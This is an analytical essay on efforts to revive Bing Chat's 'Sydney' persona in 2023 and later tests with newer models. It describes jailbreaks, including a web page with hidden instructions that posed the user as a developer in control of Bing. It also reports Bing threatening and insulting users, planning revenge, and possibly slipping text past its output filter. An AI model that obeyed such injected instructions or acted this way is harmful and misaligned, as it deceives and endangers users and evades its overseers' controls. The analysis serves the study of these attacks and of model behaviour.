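The exchange gives no reason to believe that Bing had such a plan. No plan was necessary, since users were publishing its conversations anyway and Bing could search the web. An old transcript might therefore reach the model through a search result, without the user pasting anything. A screenshot of the user's messages would then not show everything that had shaped the reply.

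### Rude replies and suggested responses

After the restrictions, Bing's old tone reappeared most clearly when a Reddit user asked how to turn on the connecting mode of a controller for Stadia, Google's video game service. According to OnMSFT, Bing gave the instructions and added, "I hope this helps, suckers." It quickly removed the reply, apologised and suggested a different topic.

No one had mentioned Sydney or pasted anything, so the user's text does not explain the insult. The user also saw the words before they disappeared, which makes this better evidence than a blank response. Still, the insult was one word in an otherwise useful answer. Bing did not call itself Sydney, express feelings, complain about its rules or return to the insult. One commenter suggested that Bing disliked Google. A simpler possibility is that the model had picked up a joking sign-off from people's instructions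 for fixing gadgets.

Set beside the February cases, the two later ones contain very little of Sydney:

| Date in 2023 | What the user supplied | Sydney's traits in the reply | How the chat ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted 13 February | mirobin: article about the leak | Hostility | Bing ended it |
| Posted 13 February | mirobin: same article, after a careful introduction | Fear, friendship, repeated short sentences | Bing asked the user to save it |
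| Posted 14 February | Von Hagen: question about himself, which led Bing to his tweet | Threats, defence of its rules | Not reported |
| Mid-February, before the limits | Thompson: questions about von Hagen, then a request to play Sydney | None at first, then plans for revenge | Filter deleted the reply; Thompson went on |
| 15–16 February | *I am Sydney*: statements modelled on the rules | Scolding | Not reported |
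| Reported 2 March | al4fred: summary of an earlier chat | None reported | The conversation continued |
| After the restrictions | Stadia user: request for technical help | One insult | Bing withdrew the reply and changed the subject |

The LessWrong post *Bing finding ways to bypass Microsoft's filters without being asked* raised the possibility that Bing was getting around the output filter through the suggested responses it displayed below each reply for the user to click on. The post discussed a Reddit screenshot in which the three suggestions seemed to form a message from Bing to the user. The author found it striking that the message sounded desperate and that nobody had asked Bing to do anything special with the suggestions.

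The author asked in the post's title whether this was reproducible. The author acknowledged that the screenshot could show a fluke or be a prankster's fake, and did not yet have access to Bing to test it. Reddit commenters said they had seen similar things, but the author found none of their examples striking.

Readers on LessWrong suggested several explanations in which the model was not trying to evade the filter. The model might write its reply and the suggestions in one step, so that removing the reply left some of its text in the wrong place. Microsoft might have been testing a different model for the suggestions. Or the model might have produced odd suggestions after reading a conversation that contained a filtered message.

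In Alba's test, Bing refused to answer a question it had suggested, which makes a fault of this kind more plausible. If the filter checked only the main reply, text it would have removed there could still appear in the suggestions. The screenshot, if genuine, would then show a part of the product that the filter didn't cover and provide little evidence of what the model was trying to do.

### Why successful posts are weak evidence

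Anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking a screenshot, and a plain text transcript is even easier to change. Even a genuine screenshot may leave out the start of the chat, where the user could have asked Bing to play a role. A screen recording that begins with an empty chat would resolve most of these doubts. Thompson, Nathan Edwards and Seth Lazar recorded their screens before the restrictions.

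Honest users could also be mistaken about what they had achieved. *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* (2023), published by Ars Technica on the day of the restrictions, describes tips that readers had sent the site that week. Some readers believed they had found a way to read other people's conversations or secret Microsoft documents, and others thought they had helped Bing break free of its restrictions. Ars Technica judged all of these to be hallucinations, false statements that the model had made up. Bing could therefore tell a user that it was Sydney and had escaped while the restrictions were still in place.

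Failures mostly went unreported. Thompson was unusual in writing that the prompts from other people's stories did not work for him. A screenshot of Bing politely changing the subject was unlikely to get as much attention on Reddit as a dramatic exchange. Know Your Meme records over 600 upvotes for a post by a user who said he had "accidentally" made Bing depressed by telling it that it could not remember conversations.

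An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort the picture. Microsoft's limits of 17 February allowed 5 turns a session and 50 a day, so a user who used every turn had ten sessions a day. If 2% of sessions brought back a recognisable Sydney, and the result of one session did not affect the next, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The chance of at least one success in a day is then about 18%.

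If 1,000 persistent users each spent a day trying, running 10,000 sessions in total, about 180 of them would have at least one success to post. Someone reading the forum that evening could find 180 genuine screenshots of Sydney and conclude that the persona was back, even though about 9,800 of the sessions had failed.

Readers cannot infer the success rate from the number of posts without knowing how many people tried. If only 0.2% of sessions succeeded, about 2% of users would succeed at least once in ten sessions, so 10,000 users would produce roughly 200 posts. A higher success rate among fewer users could produce the same number. Users could also make more attempts by keeping sessions shorter than five turns. Someone who stopped after one turn each time could start 50 chats in a day and, at a 2% success rate, would have a 64% chance of seeing Sydney at least once.

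Users such as mirobin learned from each failure, which would raise their chances, and people copied methods from one another, so real attempts were not independent, though the example assumes they were. No one knows how many users were trying. The *#FreeSydney* petition gathered 1,661 signatures, and PiunikaWeb (2023) found numerous tweets and Reddit posts supporting the campaign by 20 February, but the tweets it quoted complained about the restrictions and did not describe attempts to get past them.

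Interest in Sydney lasted into the spring. In May, Microsoft's Kevin Scott said that users might eventually be able to adjust the metaprompt and talk to Sydney, according to OnMSFT. He also said that the company had joke Sydney merchandise for its staff. He was describing a possible future feature, so his remarks do not show that anyone could reach the persona then.

Bing was also changing so quickly that one user's result was a poor guide to what another would see. The petition complaining that Microsoft had "gutted" Sydney dates from 15 February, two days before the company announced any limits. Unless somebody edited the text later, at least one user thought the character had already changed. By the time al4fred described his summaries on 2 March, Microsoft was introducing the tone settings, and two people who pasted the same text into Bing that day could have been talking to differently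 trained models.

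## The Bring Sydney Back web page of April and May 2023

The best documented revival of 2023 came from Bring Sydney Back, a web page that the entrepreneur Cristiano Giardina put online at the end of April. He announced it on Twitter on 30 April, 72 days after Microsoft restricted Bing Chat. He wrote that anyone who opened the page in Microsoft's Edge browser, with Bing's chat panel beside it, was "now chatting with Sydney".

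Matt Burgess reported on the page in WIRED on 25 May, in *The Security Hole at the Heart of ChatGPT and Bing*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen* gives much the same account and mentions no test of its own, so it adds little independent support. Still, unlike the Reddit posts, this case has a named author, a dated announcement, a public page that strangers could try, and a reporter who tested the method and got a response from Microsoft.

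In Giardina's conversations, Bing asked him to marry it, wrote of "isolation and silence", and said it wanted to be human and would like to be "me. But more". All of this resembles what Bing had told Kevin Roose in February, but Giardina had written part of the character himself, in text that visitors to his page could not see.

### Instructions hidden in a page

The hidden text was about 160 words long. People looking at the page would miss it, but Bing could read it if the user had given permission. Microsoft's *Bing Chat*, a help page for the Edge version, describes the Page context setting, which let the chatbot refer to whatever web page was open. Microsoft intended it for ordinary uses, such as choosing a wine to go with a recipe or comparing two coffee makers. Users had to turn the setting on only once, and it then applied to every page they opened until they turned it off.

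Giardina used indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through a page or document it reads rather than through the user's message. Microsoft (2025) describes the risk as an attacker supplying data that the model "misinterprets as instructions". When a user asks about a page, the page's text enters the model's context, and the model may follow instructions in that text as it followed the injections users typed in February.

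According to TechRadar, Giardina's text presented the user as a Microsoft developer with ultimate control over Bing. Marvin von Hagen had similarly posed as an OpenAI developer in February to get Bing's rules, but he typed the claim into the chat.

The weakness was publicly known two months before Giardina used it. On 1 March, Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* described a demonstration in which security researchers planted instructions in a website. When a user visited the site with Bing open, the chatbot turned into a "Social Engineer" that tried to extract the user's personal information. Giardina's page used the same kind of attack to bring back Sydney, a character people wanted to meet.

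Unlike the victims whom security researchers worry about, his visitors mostly knew what they were doing, since his tweet pointed them to instructions for turning on the setting. But their screenshots are no easier to interpret, because the hidden text never appeared among the user's messages. A visitor could have typed only polite questions, received a declaration of love and posted a genuine screenshot in which Bing seemed to have volunteered it.

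Giardina's 160 words, about 1,000 characters, were short enough to paste into the chat, since the Reddit user al4fred had allowed 2,000 characters for his summaries in March. But a web page stayed open when Bing cleared the conversation, so a new chat could read the same instructions without the user pasting anything. The page may also have avoided checks that Microsoft applied to users' messages, although neither WIRED nor TechRadar establishes that pasting the same words would have failed.

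Giardina said he built the page to raise awareness of indirect prompt injection and to show people what it was like to talk to an unconstrained chatbot. Neither purpose required him to find out whether the February persona had survived, and a vivid character served both better than a faithful copy of that persona would have.

### Two weeks of access and Microsoft's response

The page had more than 1,000 visitors within 24 hours, but nobody published a count of conversations with Sydney. Some visitors presumably never talked to Sydney because they were only curious, used another browser or didn't turn on the required setting. The replies that the press quoted came from Giardina's own chats.

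In mid-May, after about two weeks, the method stopped working. Giardina then moved the text from his web page to a document hosted on Microsoft's own cloud service, and the method briefly worked again. The prompt failed when WIRED tried it shortly before publishing its article. This was the only test by an outsider in the press accounts, and it came after Microsoft had had more than three weeks to react. It shows that access had ended by then, but not whether Giardina's earlier results were typical.

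Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, told WIRED that the company was blocking suspicious websites and improving the systems that filter prompts before they reach its models. Blocking a page like Giardina's would stop Bing from reading anything at that address, while a prompt filter examines the text and could catch the same instructions wherever they appeared.

The order of events is consistent with Microsoft blocking the page first and filtering its text later. A block on the page alone would explain why the same words still worked from a different address. They may have stopped working later because the filter had begun to detect them, or because Microsoft had blocked the document too. However, Roulston spoke in general terms, and Bing was changing often enough in those months that an unrelated update to the model or the metaprompt could have caused either failure.

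Microsoft later described both kinds of defence in more detail. In March 2024 it announced "prompt shields", which developers building their own assistants could use to detect and block attempts to make a model misbehave. Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI products at Microsoft, called indirect attacks "a unique challenge and threat", according to Fortune (2024). By July 2025 Microsoft was listing several layers of protection, including system prompts hardened against outside instructions and a technique called Spotlighting, which isolates untrusted text from the rest of the input. Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) adds that the company can update its global list of sites unsafe for Copilot to read "within hours".

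These documents postdate Giardina's page by ten months or more, so they cannot show what Microsoft did to it. They suggest that Microsoft responded much more slowly in 2023, if it blocked the page deliberately, because a well-publicised site with "Sydney" in its name lasted about a fortnight. They also show that Microsoft still treated the underlying problem as something to contain with several defences two years after Giardina had used it to bring back Sydney.

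### Traits that Giardina asked for

Giardina wrote in the hidden text that Sydney loves to talk about her feelings, so he was in effect telling Bing to reply emotionally. The replies show that Bing's restrictions, which were meant to prevent such talk, had failed. But emotion alone does not show that the old persona was still there, because a model with no trace of Sydney could follow the same instruction.

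The rest of the quoted material is harder to sort, because the press accounts reveal only part of the text:

| What Bing wrote | Closest known part of the hidden text | Was the trait requested? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the character of Sydney | The name Sydney | Yes |
| Talk of its emotions | Sydney loves to talk about her feelings | Yes |
| A proposal of marriage | The same line | Emotion, yes; love for the user, not as far as is known |
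| "Isolation and silence" | The same line | Emotion, yes; past confinement, not as far as is known |
| A wish to be human, and to be "me. But more" | None known | Not as far as is known |

The marriage proposal is the most interesting item. A character who loves to discuss her feelings could say that she is cheerful, nervous or bored. Love for the person in the chat is much more specific, and Bing had expressed it to Roose in February without being asked. The proposal is even odder if Bing took Giardina for a developer with power over it, since nothing in that premise suggests romance.

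There are still ordinary explanations. By late April the story of Sydney and Roose was among the best-known facts about Bing, and the chatbot in the Edge sidebar could search the web. If it looked up the name it had just been given, it would have found the declaration of love within seconds. The articles quote Bing's side of the conversation, but Giardina's messages matter too, because a proposal would mean much less after an hour of flirtation than after an unrelated question.

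The phrase "isolation and silence" may have come from the page's title, Bring Sydney Back, which implies that Sydney had been away. In February, Bing had adopted a favourite colour from a user's message, so it could easily have turned the title into a memory of being shut away. Press reports of the restrictions, if it found any, would have given it the same idea. The phrase may describe the public story about the persona rather than anything that had happened to the model.

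The wish to be human is least connected to the known instructions, and Bing had expressed something like it to Roose. But Roose had invited it to speak as its repressed "shadow self", and stories about machines that long to be human are so common that a model could produce the theme for almost any emotional robot. The wording is too short to help. WIRED printed it as "me. But more", which somewhat resembles the clipped style people associated with Sydney, but TechRadar joined the same words with a comma, which removes the resemblance.

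The quoted replies contain no threats, scolding or insistence on obvious errors. The character on Giardina's page was much more like the Sydney who had courted Roose than the one who had scolded users about the date. Giardina had asked for a character with feelings and had given the user complete authority, which may have made quarrels less likely. He may also have received hostile replies that the press did not quote.

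The full hidden text and the rest of the page would help show where these traits came from. If the remaining words mentioned love, captivity or a desire to be human, Bing was doing little more than following instructions when it raised those subjects. If they mentioned none of these, Bing must have got the traits from another source, possibly its training, its search results or Giardina's messages. Distinguishing between those sources would require complete transcripts and a record of any searches.

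A more informative test than either would have been to replace "Sydney" with an invented name, leave the rest of the page unchanged, and check whether the new character also proposed marriage. If it did, the line about feelings would be enough to explain the proposal. If it only chatted about its moods, the name "Sydney" would seem to have contributed as well. No such test of Giardina's page appears in the press accounts, and the version of Bing he used is no longer available.

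In two other demonstrations, chatbots took on characters they had not been known for. The researchers whose work Willison linked to had turned Bing into a scheming social engineer in the same way. The security researcher Johann Rehberger edited one of his YouTube videos so that ChatGPT, reading the transcript through a plug-in, took on a personality called Genie and told a joke. Hidden text could evidently create a new character as well as recall an old one, so getting Bing to act as Sydney does not prove that the persona was already there.

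The argument that a prompt induced a persona can be taken too far. In the essay *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern, who writes about AI under a pseudonym, predicts that later models will harbour Sydney-like characters that are hard to draw out. He expects that reaching them may take so much prompting that "everyone will dismiss it" as something the prompt induced. He was writing about models released after Bing Chat, but the dispute over Giardina's page is also about whether the prompt induced the persona.

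It is fair to dismiss the name and the emotional tone, because Giardina supplied them. It is too quick to dismiss the proposal, because 160 words cannot specify every detail of a character and the model had to fill in the rest from somewhere. The page is therefore strong evidence that the restricted Bing could still talk like Sydney when it read a suitable text, but much weaker evidence that the February persona had survived in the model and only needed a way to reappear.

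### How long Sydney stayed within reach

Giardina's dates conflict with a claim in later research. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, a paper about imitations of Sydney by newer models, Milička and Bednářová (2026) write in passing, without citing a source, that Microsoft modified Bing "in a few weeks" so that users could no longer invoke the persona. Giardina's page went online nearly 12 weeks after Bing Chat's launch and was still working in the 13th week.

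The claim reasonably describes ordinary use. Davey Alba's attempt to use the old name had failed by 22 February, and there are few dated accounts of a full revival in the following weeks. But the claim is literally false if WIRED's report is accurate and a character brought out by hidden instructions counts as Sydney. Someone who regards Giardina's chatbot as a new character with an old name could accept both the claim of a few weeks and the events of May.

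Microsoft's language suggests that it toned Sydney down rather than removed it. In an interview quoted in OnMSFT's *Sydney, Microsoft’s infamously unpredictable chatbot, could make a comeback* (2023), Microsoft's Kevin Scott recalled that users were irritated "that we dialed it down". The article appeared on 26 May, a day after WIRED's, but Scott was talking about the reaction to the February restrictions and did not mention Giardina.

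In February 2024, users again said Sydney was back when Copilot, the renamed Bing Chat, threatened people who had sent it a prompt circulating online.

A much later end date, 6 August 2024, has also circulated. It comes from a tweet that day by a user called Lina, who wrote that Microsoft had removed "the model" from the options in Copilot Pro, the paid version of the service. On this view, subscribers had access to the model behind Sydney until then, almost 18 months after the launch.

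Other users confirm that something disappeared. On 7 August, ejihnen (2024) reported on Microsoft's support forum that the switches for choosing between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in Copilot Pro had been missing for days. The user had checked several versions of Edge, as well as Chrome and the iPhone app. Another subscriber replied that they could no longer chat with "the old creative model", their reason for subscribing, and a third had lost the options too.

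These posts suggest that the options disappeared a few days before Lina's tweet, and they don't mention Sydney. "Old" could refer to any model that had been available for a while, and Microsoft had been using differently trained models for its tone modes since March 2023. The creative model that people missed in 2024 may not have been the one that quarrelled with users in the first week. Only Microsoft could confirm that the two were the same, and neither the tweet nor the forum thread includes a statement from the company.

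Even if they were the same, the August date would apply to the model, not the persona. A subscriber could have used the original model every day under instructions and filters that kept Sydney out of its replies. The latest 2023 revival with a named author and press coverage is still Giardina's, which had ended by the time WIRED tested it in late May.

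## Tests of the name and the leaked rules on later models

Nobody can repeat the 2023 attempts, because that version of Bing Chat no longer exists, but researchers can still give the same cues to other models. Milička and Bednářová of Charles University in Prague did this with 12 models in a February 2026 paper. They used the name Sydney and the leaked rules, two of the cues Bing users had tried, but not passages from old conversations.

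They did not expect to recreate the original. By their account, Bing Chat ran on versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 that are no longer available and that OpenAI probably never offered to outside developers. Anyone who gives the old rules to the public version of GPT-4 is therefore testing a different model.

### The fable experiment

Every model received the same requests under three conditions. The first, a baseline, had no system prompt. The second, which the researchers call Classic Sydney, used the leaked Bing rules as the system prompt, in a copy posted online on 11 February 2023. The third, Memetic Sydney, used only "You are Sydney", so any information about the character had to come from the model's training.

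The request came from an imaginary parent who wanted a very long fairy tale about two animals, with a hidden metaphor in it. There were six topics:

- anything the model thought important for the child
- the model's own situation
- human-AI coexistence
- AI-human coexistence, the same topic with the order reversed
- the ideal relationship between two AIs
- the ideal relationship between two humans

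The researchers included the model's own situation so that a persona could talk about itself indirectly, without setting off safeguards. Seven animals, including an octopus, a shark and a hedgehog, gave 21 pairs. Combining these with six topics made 126 requests per model in each condition. With three conditions and 12 models, the planned total was 4,536 texts.

Milička and Bednářová set their requests in advance and released the refusals along with the stories, so their results avoid the bias towards successes in the 2023 posts.

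The paper gives the number of models tested as 12 but lists only 11. The twelfth, labelled Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model, appears in the files of *AI Sydney Corpus*, which Milička and Bednářová (2025) deposited in a Czech language archive. The paper also gives its "Gemini 2.5 Pro" the technical identifier of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it is unclear which of Google's models wrote those texts.

### Refusals under the leaked rules

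The leaked rules made some models refuse to write the story much more often. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests in this condition (47%), and GPT-4o refused 25 (20%). In the one refusal that Milička and Bednářová quote, GPT-4o politely declined to write about its situation, with none of Sydney's temper, and offered a story about a whale and a shark with more general themes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted differently. It pointed out that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the fable anyway.

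In the deposited files, exactly 59 of the texts Claude 3 Opus wrote under the leaked rules are about 1 kB or smaller, roughly a paragraph or two, so these are very probably the refusals. Only one text is that short with no system prompt, and only one with just the name. The requests were identical, so the rules must have caused nearly all the refusals.

The short texts came from all 21 requests about the model's own situation and 20 of the 21 about two AIs, but only 2 of the 42 about humans and AI living together. The rules told Claude 3 Opus to keep its instructions and alias confidential, which may have made it less likely to describe itself. That would not explain why it balked at a story about two AIs but readily wrote one about an AI and a human.

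Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 11 very short texts under the leaked rules, all about its own situation. This agrees with the paper's remark that the combination caused problems in every model, though Claude Opus 4 wrote no texts that short in the same condition.

Shortly after reporting that Claude 3 Opus had the highest refusal rate, Milička and Bednářová write that it "roleplayed Sydney without restrictions", which is hard to reconcile with their figures. It seems more likely that they meant Claude Opus 4, the model missing from their list, than that they were describing the condition with only the name, where Claude 3 Opus hardly ever refused, because the surrounding sentences are about the leaked rules. Either way, the sentence is not evidence that Claude 3 Opus became Sydney when it read the old rules.

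### The effect on length

Milička and Bednářová report that all the models wrote shorter texts under the leaked rules. The sizes of their annotated files allow a rough comparison of length, because each file has one line per word, with grammatical labels. The figures below are file sizes in megabytes, rounded to whole numbers, and each covers all of a model's texts in one condition.

| Model | No system prompt | Name only | Leaked rules |
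|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58 | 32 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 41 | 39 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| Gemini (version uncertain) | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its fables after objecting to the name, but they came to about a twentieth of the length it produced with no system prompt. Claude 3 Opus looks unaffected partly because of rounding and partly because five long fables written under the leaked rules made up for many of the refusals. Those five were between 14 and 17 kB each, while none of its texts without a system prompt exceeded about 4 kB.

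The rules describe a search chatbot, and a model may keep its answers short when playing that role. Other product instructions that didn't mention Sydney might have shortened the fables just as much. The experiment did not test such instructions, so the drop in length cannot be attributed to the persona.

The name alone had little effect on length in most models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose texts shrank by almost half, though brevity was not among the complaints about Sydney in 2023.

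### Repeated phrases under the name alone

The paper's most direct evidence of a likeness to Sydney is stylistic. Sydney often wrote strings of short, nearly identical sentences, which Milička and Bednářová consider typical of "Binglish". They cite Deepa Gupta's November 2022 forum post as a classic example.

They found the same habit in newer models that had received only the name. In a fable by Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a turtle and a hedgehog, one animal admits to the other: "I don't know. I'm confused. I'm afraid. I made a mistake. I need help." The other then makes a matching series of confessions.

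The passage does sound like Sydney, but it is a single example from thousands of texts, and the paper does not report how often such passages occur in each condition. Fairy tales are full of repetition, and a model with no system prompt might write the same kind of speech for a frightened turtle. The case would be much stronger if the pattern were several times more common with the name than without it. The corpus has the data for that count, but the researchers left it for later work, along with a fuller analysis of style.

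Milička and Bednářová think Sydney's original habit of repeating itself probably came from a badly chosen sampling method, the procedure by which software picks each next word from the model's predictions. They used a standard setting in their own tests, and they note that large current models no longer have this problem. If they are right about 2023, a newer model that repeats itself when called Sydney does so for a different reason, possibly because it is imitating text that the old fault produced.

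*Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024), a study of language models based on linguistic anthropology, gives the original Sydney more credit. When Kevin Roose told Sydney that he liked it as a chatbot but found the conversation "pretty weird", Sydney repeated his sentence back almost unchanged, replacing "weird" with "normal". The study treats this as creative wordplay that merges "me" and "you" into "us".

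A bad sampling method could make a model repeat its own phrases, but it less obviously explains a reply that turns somebody else's sentence around. The fable experiment could reproduce Sydney's lists of short sentences, but a parent's one-line request gives the model very little to echo, so the experiment cannot settle whether bad sampling explains the way Sydney played with the other person's words.

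### What the later models had read

In February 2023, Bing Chat got the name Sydney mainly from its system prompt. A model that answers to the name today could have learned it in training, because users and journalists have since published Sydney's conversations on social media, in blogs and in newspapers, and that material has entered the training data of later models. Milička and Bednářová chose the word "memetic" because the character now spreads through copies and retellings.

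The name may therefore evoke Sydney's reputation. Text about Sydney includes real conversations as well as commentary and other secondary material, and all of it focuses on the most famous episodes. A model trained on this text could produce a Sydney more lovesick or more menacing than the one most people met. The researchers say that Memetic Sydney need not closely match the original.

A 2025 model that behaves like Sydney when given the name may have learned to do so from articles written after Microsoft restricted Bing. Its behavior would therefore not show that the name alone could have brought out the persona in late February 2023. At that time, Bing could search for news about Sydney, but its underlying model had probably learned little about the character.

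Comparing older and newer models would help to separate the two possibilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 belong to the families that Milička and Bednářová connect with the original Sydney, while most of the other models were trained on text that already included the story. If the name produced Sydney's habits only in the newer models, their training data would be the likely reason. The corpus covers both groups, but Milička and Bednářová do not compare them.

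Like Giardina's page, the test also had no control for the name. Running it with another first name would show whether the turtle story's confessional tone has anything to do with Bing.

### Fables as a substitute for chats

The researchers chose fables to study how models imagine relations between humans and AI, and fables suit that purpose. They are less suitable for judging a revival of Sydney, because the model writes a fable in a single turn, with no one to argue against, and attributes any affection or resentment to the animals.

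Nobody rated the texts for their likeness to Sydney either. Milička and Bednářová list as an open question whether the two Sydneys, one evoked by the name and the other by the leaked rules, act more independently than the default persona. They also leave open whether the two are closer to each other than to the default persona, so the assumption that the name and the rules evoke the same character is untested.

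The researchers also put the cues in the system prompt, whereas Bing's users in 2023 could only put them in a message, subject to Microsoft's own instructions and output filter. A cue that works in the experiment might therefore have failed in Bing. But each test was a single request, and Sydney had most often appeared in long conversations, so a cue that seems weak in a fable might have had more effect in a chat.

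The refusals are the result most relevant to the people who pasted the leaked rules into Bing. The February rules told the model to be positive and discreet, and later models given those rules became more guarded or wrote less, as someone who had read the rules but never heard of Sydney would expect.

### The claim that other companies' models readily become Sydney

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a paper on governing AI's influence on culture, uses Sydney as a small example of AI-generated culture feeding back into AI training. According to the main text, researchers "demonstrated" that models from different vendors could easily be prompted to behave like Sydney. Sahoo concludes that the training loop, not people, had spread the character.

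Sahoo did not test this and does not name the models, describe the prompts or say how often they worked. The appendix attributes the observation to one source, Evan Hubinger's 2023 LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. The wording in the appendix is also weaker, since Hubinger only "notes" that other models could be prompted this way, which suggests a remark more than an experiment. Unless somebody added to the post later, it could only have covered models available in 2023, and few of those would have been trained late enough to learn from Sydney's conversations.

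The conclusion about the training loop also leaves out much of what people did. Users sought the character out, as Sahoo acknowledges, and journalists published the results. Someone still has to ask a model trained on that material to be Sydney.

The fable corpus gives some support to a narrower form of the claim. Models from five companies wrote stories after being told that they were Sydney, and Milička and Bednářová say that newer models can simulate the persona. But the only passage they quote to show Sydney's style comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replied that it was Claude when it was given the full Bing rules.

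## Why these cues could bring the persona back, and whether it was role-play

A revival of Sydney could have had at least five causes, and each has different implications for how much of the February persona remained:

- **Continuation:** the model continued a document in which Sydney was already speaking.
- **Training link:** Microsoft's training had tied the codename to the manner.
- **Requested role:** the model played a character that the user described.
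- **Retrieval:** the name led Bing to fetch articles about Sydney.
- **Hidden default:** Sydney was still the model's normal character, and the restrictions only hid it.

Several of these could have operated in the same chat.

### Continuing a document in which Sydney speaks

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define a language model as a probability distribution over the next word given the words so far, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). If the context contains a few examples of a pattern, the model will often continue it without further training.

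An old Sydney transcript shows a user's message followed by an emotional reply several times over, so another emotional reply becomes a likely continuation. The word "Sydney" alone gives the model almost nothing to continue. The leaked rules contain the name many times but none of Sydney's speech, so continuing them should produce formal text.

Shanahan and colleagues add that a company can describe its chatbot only briefly in the system prompt, and that the conversation extends or overwrites this description. This fits Microsoft's remark, in its review of the first week, that the model sometimes took on the user's tone, which could lead to a style the company "didn't intend". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* quoted this remark but presented the mirroring as part of the design.

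Mirroring explains Bing's warmth towards Kevin Roose, who had told it that he trusted and liked it, but not its insult to the Stadia user, who had asked a neutral technical question.

### A name tied to a manner in training

When Bing Chat was new, the pseudonymous writer Gwern conjectured that it ran on an early GPT-4 with little or no RLHF, the training on human ratings that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Gwern thought Microsoft had instead hurriedly fine-tuned the model on sample dialogues.

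Gwern inferred from circumstantial evidence that Microsoft had put a new model into an old chatbot system and probably kept the old data. At the launch, Sarah Bird of Microsoft had described Bing's training, and Gwern saw nothing in her account that resembled ChatGPT's training. Mikhail Parakhin said that the first Sydney had used an older model, Turing-Megatron, and that the current one used the best model OpenAI had produced. The old data might include years of small talk and emojis from bots such as Xiaoice, which young people in China used for casual conversation. That would help explain why a search assistant talked about its feelings and used smiling emojis.

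Microsoft later confirmed that Bing used GPT-4 and said it had begun studying the model in the late summer of 2022. The claim that the model lacked feedback training has weaker support, mainly the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the model further. Gwern nevertheless came to consider the conjecture confirmed.

The conjecture explains why the model might produce an unstable character better than it explains why a name would bring one back. The name would do this if the training dialogues labelled the chatbot's lines "Sydney", but Microsoft has not published those dialogues. Gwern also suggested that the name itself might have an effect, because the model could associate it with a certain kind of passive-aggressive young woman. Giving the same model a different name would have tested that suggestion.

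If training had linked the name Sydney to the persona, that link would also have weakened when Microsoft changed the training. By 1 March Parakhin was describing models that had been through RLHF, so the name could have brought the persona back in mid-February and failed to a month later.

### Playing a character the user describes

Shanahan and colleagues' paper, which *Nature* published in November 2023, draws on simulator theory, which another pseudonymous writer, janus, set out in 2022. The theory treats the model, together with the software that picks its words, as a simulator, and calls the characters in the text it produces "simulacra". Many characters are compatible with the opening lines, and each further line rules some out, so the character is not fixed at the start.

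Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not necessarily settled on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

A user could have applied the same test to a revived Sydney's account of its past by asking it in many new chats what had happened to it since February. If the story changed each time, the model was probably inventing it. A consistent story would suggest that the answer came from training, the system prompt or a web page. Nobody appears to have published such a test on Bing.

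Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model's characters come from stories in its training data. Two of their examples are the rejected lover and the AI that attacks people to protect itself, which match Sydney's two most famous moods. A user who writes the start of either story can expect the model to continue it.

Bing could also give vivid performances of personas that did not already exist. Before the restrictions, Ben Thompson asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite. In his account on Stratechery, Bing named this character Venom, put a devil emoji after each of its lines and described how it might take revenge on Kevin Liu. Bing later invented Fury, another opposite, and Riley, who claimed to have more freedom than Sydney.

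### Rules that suggest their own violation

Some writers expected the rules themselves to produce a rebellious Sydney. The best-known version of this idea is *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 forum post named after Luigi's rival in Nintendo's games. It claims that training a model to have a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.

The post gives three related reasons. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum notice banning talk of pink elephants makes a reader expect such talk. A detailed description of a polite character also provides most of what is needed to describe a rude one, since each trait only has to be reversed. Stories that introduce a hero usually introduce an opponent with the opposite qualities.

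A commenter on the post applied this to Bing's instructions. If Microsoft told the model that Sydney must not discuss its emotions or disagree with users, the model might infer that Sydney needed such strict control and probably hated it. Pasting the rules into a chat should then bring out resentment. The fable experiment is only weak evidence against this, because it used the February rules, which lacked the ban on disagreement.

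The post also conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the rude character, because a rude character can pretend to be polite but a polite one would hardly ever be rude. One hostile line is therefore strong evidence about which character is speaking, and a polite line is much weaker evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the text so far makes a polite character 95% likely and a secretly rude one 5% likely. The polite character writes a hostile line 0.1% of the time, and the rude one 10% of the time. One hostile line would lower the probability of the polite character from 95% to about 16%, while ten polite lines in a row would instead raise it only to about 98%.

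By the same numbers, the change need not be permanent, because about 16 polite lines after the hostile one would make the two characters equally likely again. The polite character would vanish for good, as the post says it does, only if a polite character would never write a hostile line.

As evidence, the post says that Bing never switched back to being friendly in the published examples. This is not true in general, since Thompson found that a search often restored the helpful Bing, and Roose got sensible advice about rakes in the middle of Bing's declaration of love. Bing then returned to the subject of love, which suggests that the persona could persist through an interruption.

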